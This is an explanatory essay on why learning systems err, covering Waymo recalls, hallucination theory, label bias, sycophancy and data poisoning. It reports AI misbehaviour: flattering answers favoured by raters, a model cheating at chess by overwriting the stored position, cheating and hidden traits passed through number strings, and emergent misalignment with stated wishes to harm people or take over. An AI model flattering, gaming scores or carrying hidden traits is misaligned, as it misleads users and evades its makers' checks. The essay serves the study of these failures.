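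Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

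A crash record up to that August could not have revealed a fault that did not yet exist. Jang points out in the paper on insurance pricing that human drivers change gradually as a population, whereas each new software release can change the risk all at once. Miles driven by an earlier version are therefore only partial evidence about the current one.

The violations continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, four of them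 before the Waymo did. The software had done better than these drivers until the remote worker gave it the wrong answer.

Schools in Austin eventually documented 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the earlier remedy was adequate. It said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

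The query does not establish why the later incidents happened. They could mean that the update failed to remove the original fault, but they could also have other causes, as the remote worker's mistake shows. Waymo's reply is some evidence of improvement, particularly in Austin, where the bus in the January case had cameras to film drivers who pass it. But a count of citations leaves out violations that nobody caught or pursued.

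Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks when a company should take its cars off the road after proof that they are breaking traffic law. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. A court can suspend one bad driver's licence and leave everyone else driving, but the same software drives every Waymo car, so there is no single bad driver to remove.

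### One gap, many cars

Waymo's cars also mishandled freeway roadworks in 2026. They drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The company restricted freeway driving there while it worked on a fix. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars. Waymo said in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

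A few weeks before that recall, Waymo had filed another because on faster roads its cars might slow down, but not stop, for water that could be too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As with the buses, the software had detected the danger but responded to it wrongly.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stalled at once at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. These figures come from *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, and not from an official account, so they deserve some caution.

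Waymo's headline safety figures reflect little of this because they count crashes. They leave out a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child, or one that stalls without anything running into it. The human benchmark also covers only surface streets, so the figures don't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on the freeways where the roadworks incidents happened.

Cars that share software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of mishandling some unusual situation. On average ten will get it wrong, and hardly ever more than 20. If 1,000 cars instead run one program, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its latest release always mishandles that situation, the average is still ten errors, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. Waymo's fleet falls between these extremes,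 because its faults appeared only in certain circumstances and most cars never encountered them.

Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Waymo changed the behaviour of more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people. Until a fix works, though, the same mistake can recur wherever the same conditions do. Plenty of people drive past stopped school buses, as five did in Austin that morning, but few would stop for one and then set off because they thought they were in its way. Driverless cars can make that mistake repeatedly and still crash far less often than people do.

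## Why can no learning system be right every time?

Waymo's engineers could try to find and fix the fault that sent cars past school buses. Even a system without faults would make some errors, because it cannot know everything about a case. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several limits of this kind. Each proof relies on assumptions, and where an assumption fails, a machine can sometimes do better than the limit.

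### Cases that look alike and end differently

Suppose the ministry has records of 1,000 road contracts that are identical in every respect its system can read, and 100 of the roads opened late. If the system forecasts "on time" for all of them, it is wrong about 100. If it forecasts "late", it is wrong about 900, and if it picks at random, its errors will on average fall somewhere in between. No rule can achieve an error rate below 10 per cent, because nothing in the records separates the late roads from the others. Statisticians call this minimum the *irreducible error*.

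The minimum error rate depends on the information the system has. Suppose the ministry starts collecting firms' accounts, and 120 of the 1,000 firms turn out to have been in financial trouble. Ninety of those finished late, compared with 10 of the other 880. A rule that forecasts "late" for firms in trouble and "on time" for the rest makes 30 + 10 = 40 mistakes, so the minimum falls to 4 per cent. It won't fall to zero, because some relevant facts, such as a flood next spring, don't exist yet when the ministry decides.

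Language models have the same limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't use the word "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. If sentences about men and women are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Current models use the whole sentence and avoid this error, but they still lack any information the user leaves out. In another example from the paper, someone asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A second user could type the same words and mean mobiles, so any single answer would be wrong for one of them, although the system could ask which they meant.

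### Two rules that fit the same archive

Even if identical cases always ended identically, a learning system would still have to judge cases unlike any in its archive. In a tiny example, the system knows only two things about each bid:

| Price | Experienced firm? | Result in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | On time |
| Low | No | Late |
| High | No | Late |
| High | Yes | Never seen |

The rules "experienced firms finish on time" and "firms finish on time only if they are experienced and cheap" both fit every past case in the archive, but they give different predictions for the next bid from an expensive, experienced firm. Nothing in the archive favours either rule.

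David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, one of several results called no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over every possible way of assigning yes-or-no answers to cases, every learning method gets exactly 50 per cent of unseen cases right, according to the summary in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). The table shows why. There are two ways to fill in the last row, and a method that predicts "on time" is right in one and wrong in the other. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 kinds of bid. An archive that covers 1,000 of them leaves 24 blank rows and nearly 17 million ways to fill them in. Any prediction for a blank row is wrong in half of those.

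The theorem assumes that all these possibilities count equally. Almost all of them have no pattern, whereas real-world problems tend to have something in common. The 2023 paper therefore argues that the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice. A method's success depends on how well its built-in preferences, called its *inductive bias*, match the problems it meets, and a preference for simple patterns is enough to learn simple data.

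In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes performance as a match between the method and the world. The usual safeguard, testing a method on examples held back from training, doesn't escape the problem, he adds, because scientists who rely on it are also favouring some kinds of world over others. The theorem shows that data alone can't guarantee successful learning, which is consistent with learning often succeeding. Turing's English children, for example, applied a sensible method to an unrepresentative sample when they decided that everybody speaks English.

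### Small samples and changed conditions

A system with the right assumptions can still go wrong if its examples are unrepresentative. Suppose 60 per cent of firms of a certain kind finish on time, so the best forecast for them is "on time". If the archive contains only five such firms, there is a 32 per cent chance that most of them finished late, and the system will learn the wrong forecast. With 101 firms, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. More data reduces this kind of error, but only if the old and new cases come from the same population.

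Distribution shift violates that condition. Suppose a system is right about 95 per cent of road bids but only 60 per cent of bids for solar parks. While solar parks make up a tenth of the work, it is right 91.5 per cent of the time. If they grow to half, its accuracy falls to 77.5 per cent, although nothing in the system has changed. Training it on another 20,000 road bids would do little to help.

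Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift among the causes of language models' errors. Their example is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be so rare in training data that certain models answer it incorrectly. They discuss distribution shift in only one paragraph, and most of their analysis concerns errors that would occur without it.

### Why language models make things up

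Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a *hallucination*. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

One might blame false statements in the training data, but the paper argues that a model would invent facts even if its training data contained no errors. The argument links producing statements to judging them. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a judge: accept a statement if its probability is above some cut-off, and reject it otherwise. The researchers imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random falsehoods. They then prove that

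share of falsehoods produced ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and the cut-off is 1/E. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The judge can go wrong in two ways. It may accept a falsehood because the model produces it with a probability above 1/E. That falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there, which is where the 2 comes from. Or the judge may reject a truth because the model gives it a low probability. A calibrated model still puts about as much total probability on statements below the cut-off as the training text does. If there are few valid statements, they can account for only a little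 of that probability, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

The limit can be close to the model's actual error rate, as with a birthday that never appears in the training text. Suppose the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the true one. This gives the judge an error rate of one half. With δ at zero, the formula then gives the model a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

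The researchers estimate how many such facts there are using a method that Turing devised. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model, and it should get at least roughly that share wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, which lowers the 20 per cent to about 19 with a billion training examples and to only about 8 with a million.

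This fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since those appear often in the text. It fits book and article references less well, because models are notorious for inventing them even though most references appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, suggest that the models store titles badly. The formula gives only a minimum, so the invented references don't contradict it, but they do show that facts seen once are not the whole explanation.

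An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, also used a strange definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this definition counts a statement as a fact simply because it belongs to the body of documents the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating if it stated a true discovery that isn't in Wikipedia. The later papers avoid this problem by starting from any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

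### Tests that reward guessing

The birthday argument applies to a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to continue text. Engineers can then train it to say "I don't know", and to some extent they do. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model should always guess, even when asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

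They propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this in the question. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, and zero by declining. The first is larger only when p is greater than t. If the examiners want answers only above 75 per cent confidence, t is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) The table shows the expected score from answering:

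| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

For the *Nature* paper, the researchers tested how scoring affected four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions. As a precaution, the researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28 per cent of the questions to about 9 per cent, and GPT-5's from 44 to 14 (calculated from the published scores). But the precaution also removed some right answers, lowering Gemini's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent and GPT-5's from 49 to 42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would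 have rejected it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers.

The models also declined to answer more often when the stated standard was higher, though not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

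The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize a useful kind of caution. It is weaker evidence that these scores cause models to present guesses as facts, since the researchers didn't train one model under each scoring rule and compare them. They were also testing their own theory, and three of the four worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint. They cite a separate study by Miao and Kearns (2025) that largely confirms the link between invented facts, facts seen once and calibration.

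A result from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported second-hand by the website Live in the Future, supports the same conclusion. In April 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 scored 57 per cent on the firm's knowledge test, the highest accuracy of any model up to then. But when it didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that all language models must hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers, because no model can learn every computable function, meaning one that a program can work out. In their proof, they treat a language model as a computable function, assume that the truth is one too, and count any mismatch between the two as a hallucination.

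Related proofs rest on a diagonal argument, according to *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). All possible models go in one numbered list, and all questions in another. The true answer to question 1 is chosen to differ from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model in the list is then wrong about at least one question.

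The reasoning is sound, but it relies on a truth constructed to make the models fail. It doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about a ministry's road contracts, and as the 2025 paper's title suggests, errors can be inevitable and still very rare. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models can't eliminate their own errors and need outside help, such as a document search system. But a model combined with a search system is still a computable function, so the theorem applies to it too.

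Kalai and colleagues reply that a system need not hallucinate, because it can decline to answer. They imagine a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never asserts a falsehood. Xu and colleagues' definition would presumably count each "I don't know" as a mismatch with the truth, so the two sides disagree more about what counts as an error than about the mathematics. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that their accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no answer anyone could find.

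The imaginary program can easily abstain because its list shows which questions it can answer. A learning system has to estimate whether it can answer correctly, and that estimate can also be wrong. Someone else must also handle the cases it declines, as with Turing's machine that avoids mistakes by giving no answer.

### Where a guarantee is possible

A program can play noughts and crosses without ever losing. It works through every possible continuation of the game and never chooses a move that lets the opponent force a win. Computer scientists have solved draughts in this sense too, but not chess. The guarantee is possible because the rules don't change, they fix the result of every position, and the program's calculations cover every position it can meet.

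Mathematical proof allows a guarantee for a different reason. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. A language model may guess and make many mistakes while looking for a proof, but Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. The user has to trust only the checker, which follows fixed rules, and not the learning system.

Lean checks a proof of the statement someone typed, but it can't check whether that was the statement they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about all whole numbers above 5, but by mistake also requires them to be below 3. No number meets both conditions, so any claim about "all such numbers" is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Similarly, the ministry could have a formal proof that its program never gives a higher score to the more expensive of two otherwise identical bids,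 but that proof wouldn't help it decide whether price should count for 60 points.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof that others can recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model and less thoroughly checked. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

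OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, correcting some of their proofs and claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, so the mistake is better evidence for checking proofs this way than against it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs Lean hasn't checked.

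Even with the Lean proofs, mathematicians have to assess the assumptions and significance of each result, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes, and a valid proof may establish something already known. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and thought only seven of them relevant; just one had a Lean proof.

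The published results are also a selection, covering fewer than one in ten of the problems OpenAI gave the model, which numbered about 4,000 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

### The same limits for people

An official who reads the same file as the machine faces the same irreducible error. She also has to generalise from the contracts she has seen, probably far fewer than 20,000, and her experience goes out of date. She may have bluffed in exams that gave no marks for a blank answer, although Kalai and colleagues think people learn outside school the value of admitting uncertainty. Xu and colleagues' theorem would apply to her too if a program could in principle reproduce her answers.

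These limits rule out a judge who is always correct, whether human or machine, but they don't show which makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the irreducible error is 10 per cent, a committee judges 75 per cent of bids correctly, and a system judges 85 per cent correctly. Both are below the 90 per cent maximum, but the system makes 100 fewer mistakes in every thousand bids. The committee might still do better on some bids by phoning a firm's previous client and learning something that isn't in the file. The ministry could give the system that information too, if someone thought to ask for it.

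## What errors does a system take over from its data and its teachers?

A learning system would make some mistakes even if all its examples were accurate, and often some are inaccurate. Some examples come from records that people kept for another purpose, some from raters who favor flattering answers, and a growing number from other AI systems. Training can unintentionally pass on errors from any of these sources.

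### Records that measure the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so many hospitals use software to choose the patients. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such commercial product, which predicted each patient's future cost and treated a high cost as a sign of great need. They found that Black patients scored lower than white patients who were equally ill.

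The cause was unequal access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment, so they run up higher bills than equally sick members of racial minorities. The software predicted those bills equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. An auditor who checked its predictions against the bills would have found nothing wrong, even though the software misjudged how sick patients were, which is what mattered to the hospitals.

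More data of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one usually gets only $7,000. A system trained on more bills will predict $10,000 and $7,000 more accurately, and a cut-off at $8,000 will still exclude the second patient.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports. The remedy was to change the label. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a fairer and more accurate version, and notes that they had studied one algorithm at one medical centre. The algorithm was a simple risk score by today's standards, but a larger model fitted to the same bills would have the same problem.

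### Raters who like to be agreed with

Engineers who train a language model on people's approval usually show raters two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r so that

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose officials who compare two equally sound assessments pick the more flattering one 60 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to their choices will then rate the flattering one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that always gives the higher-scoring answer will choose the flattering one every time, rather than 60 per cent of the time. It will even choose a flattering answer over a sounder one if the loss of soundness lowers the score by less than 0.41. Engineers usually penalise the system for moving far from its original behaviour, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove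 it.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, but after the release users posted examples of it praising obviously bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery.

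Flattery did not disappear with that update. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found it common across the leading public models. Flattering answers could make people less willing to take responsibility or mend a quarrel, but people trusted and preferred the models that flattered them. A company that trains a model on its users' preferences will therefore tend to make it more flattering unless the company measures flattery separately.

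### Scores that stand in for the task

A system can't raise an automatic score by charming a human rater, but it may still raise the score without doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) measured a simple case in which Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available language model, played against a chess program and could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the stored position of the pieces. The ordinary model tried to cheat in seven of 64 games (10.9 per cent).

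The test was designed to elicit cheating, so the rate doesn't measure how often such systems cheat at ordinary work. But office work can reward cheating too. If a ministry scored an AI agent by how many roads its database listed as finished, the agent could raise its score by editing the database.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Developers often train a new model, the *student*, on material written by an existing model, the *teacher*. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that the student can acquire the teacher's traits even from material that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called *subliminal learning*. Dubiński and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a habit of cheating could pass from one model to another through lists of numbers.

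*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give the teacher model a standing instruction saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue strings of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then *fine-tune* the student (train an already trained model further) on about 10,000 of these strings. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" far more often than before.

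The numbers carry a statistical trace of the instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show why. Call the teacher's instruction s\*, and ask how surprising its numbers would be to the same model under some other instruction s, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to them:

average surprise under s = constant + D(s\*, s)

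D measures how far the model's choice of numbers under s differs from its choice under s\*. It is never negative, and is zero when the choices are identical. So no instruction can fit the numbers better, on average, than the one that produced them. Hu and colleagues built a program that searches for the best-fitting instruction, and in 18 of 20 attempts it named the teacher's favourite animal. It sometimes found the trait even in data that had not noticeably changed the student.

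One explanation is that fine-tuning passes the trait to the student by teaching it a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal calculations that pushes its behaviour in one direction. In the experiments of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students always learned the teacher's vector, though they didn't always show the trait in their answers. The explanation is probably incomplete, because when Dubiński and colleagues passed on the skill of counting letters, the student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the best single vector they could find reached only 48.8 per cent.

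Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same base model. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to a student from another company's model family, the student's accuracy was 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for a control. Other researchers have seen traits pass between families when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) think this happens because those answers contain faint traces of meaning.

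### Does it depend on the training method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an accident of a particular way of fine-tuning. Adjusting every parameter of a large model is expensive, so researchers often use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the model's tables of weights and trains a small addition to each. For a table W₀ with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, B and A, and the model then uses

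W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r, the *rank*, is the width of the thin tables, and α controls the size of the change. Rank 8 requires training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues found that a love of cats passed on best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned every parameter. AI research agents also found this hump-shaped curve, according to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026).

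Feng and colleagues reply that the hump appeared because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. With a suitable rate for each rank, the hump vanished, and students with the lowest ranks acquired the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 strings, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 strings, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly.

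LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so their figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what a typical developer should expect.

Their reply also doesn't address another finding by Nief and colleagues, that the trait may appear only under the standing instruction used in training. One student was trained under an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". It named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that instruction, but in only 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default one. Feng and colleagues used the same instruction in training and testing, so they could not have seen this. A developer who tests a student under the wrong instruction might conclude that it had acquired nothing.

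Later experiments have found subliminal learning in more models, but the student often ends up with something other than the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, used five open models and found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 comparisons. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, told some teachers to hate cats, but their students mostly picked up the topic without the dislike. When asked which animal they loved, these students said cats 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the students of cat-loving teachers and 8 per cent for the original model.

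A student model can also pick up cheating from its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher so that it cheated in nearly every chess game, then trained three students on 100,000 number strings it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent, so training on number strings did not by itself cause the cheating.

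The students in this experiment received more than the numbers. They learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next piece of text, which carry more information than its choices alone. Companies sometimes train models this way, but the researchers don't claim to know how often traits spread like this in commercial training. If traits do spread this way, reading the training data won't reliably reveal it, because the data may contain nothing that a person would recognise as cheating.

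### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A model can also learn bad behaviour that its training examples don't contain. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what a system's makers want.

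The best-known rate, 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. One model completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and making them beg before shooting.

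GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs, and those two each have more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and found that they usually learned the programming task before their other behaviour got worse. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. They counted the effect as avoided if there was no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, so a small deterioration could have gone unnoticed.

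*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. The choice of training data may explain some of the disagreement, since Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that training on bad medical or security advice does more damage than training on insecure code. Researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects. The damage also varies from question to question, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), so a short test can easily miss it. A ministry that fine-tuned a model to draft tenders would naturally test it on tenders, where the damage might not appear.

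### Errors that come back to people

People who work with a biased system may also learn its bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. They then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad.

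The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If 53 per cent of the answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which, a model that always says "sad" agrees with 53 per cent of them, while one that says "sad" at random 53 per cent of the time agrees with only 50.2 per cent (0.53² + 0.47²). Training a model to maximise agreement therefore favours always saying "sad". Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the model on random labels of which 53 per cent were "sad", and it called every set sad. When they took accurate labels and switched 3 per cent of them to "sad", the model's bias stayed at 3 per cent.

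New participants then judged each set, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. Before this they had said "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While working with the model they did so 56.3 per cent of the time, counting only the answers they gave before seeing the model's. The bias grew as they went on. It also grew, but less, when the researchers misled people about whether the answers they saw came from a person or a machine:

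| Source of the other answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

When people knew that the answers they saw came from other people, their judgements didn't shift significantly. They changed their own answer in 11 per cent of disagreements with a person, compared with 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI, so some of the bias came from the machine's reputation for being right. But judging faces seen for half a second is very different from awarding contracts, and these experiments don't show how long such a bias would last.

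Defenders of algorithms can reply that bias is easier to measure and correct in software than in a person. The health-care case supports them, because researchers could compare the software's scores with patients' illnesses and then change the label it was trained to predict. Nobody can retrain a doctor that way. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method called AEquity that needed only 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of those available, to identify which of several possible labels would produce the least bias.

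These corrections depend on having a better measure to check against. The hospital records included illnesses as well as bills, but the ministry has no record of how well the losing bidders would have built the roads.

Correcting biased software also doesn't automatically remove the bias its users have picked up. It may help, though. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked people to judge the movement of dots, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. People may therefore not know that they have picked up a machine's bias.

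## Can someone corrupt what a system learns?

Anyone who can add records to a system's training data can also mislead it on purpose. Suppose the ministry's system calculates a fair price for a kilometre of road as the mean of 100 past contracts, each at 1.0 million. A contractor who wants prices to rise adds five false records at 5 million. The mean becomes (100 × 1 + 5 × 5) / 105, or 1.19 million, so fewer than 5 per cent of the records have raised the price by 19 per cent. One number can shift a mean by any amount if it is large enough, and a single false record at 20 million would also have raised the price to 1.19 million.

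The median, the middle price when all the prices are put in order, stays at 1.0 million. The contractor would need at least 100 false records, as many as the honest ones, to move it. Statisticians call a measure like this *robust*. Real prices vary, so false records shift the median slightly. If the 100 honest prices were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 million, five false ones would raise the median from 1.00 to about 1.01 million, however extreme they were.

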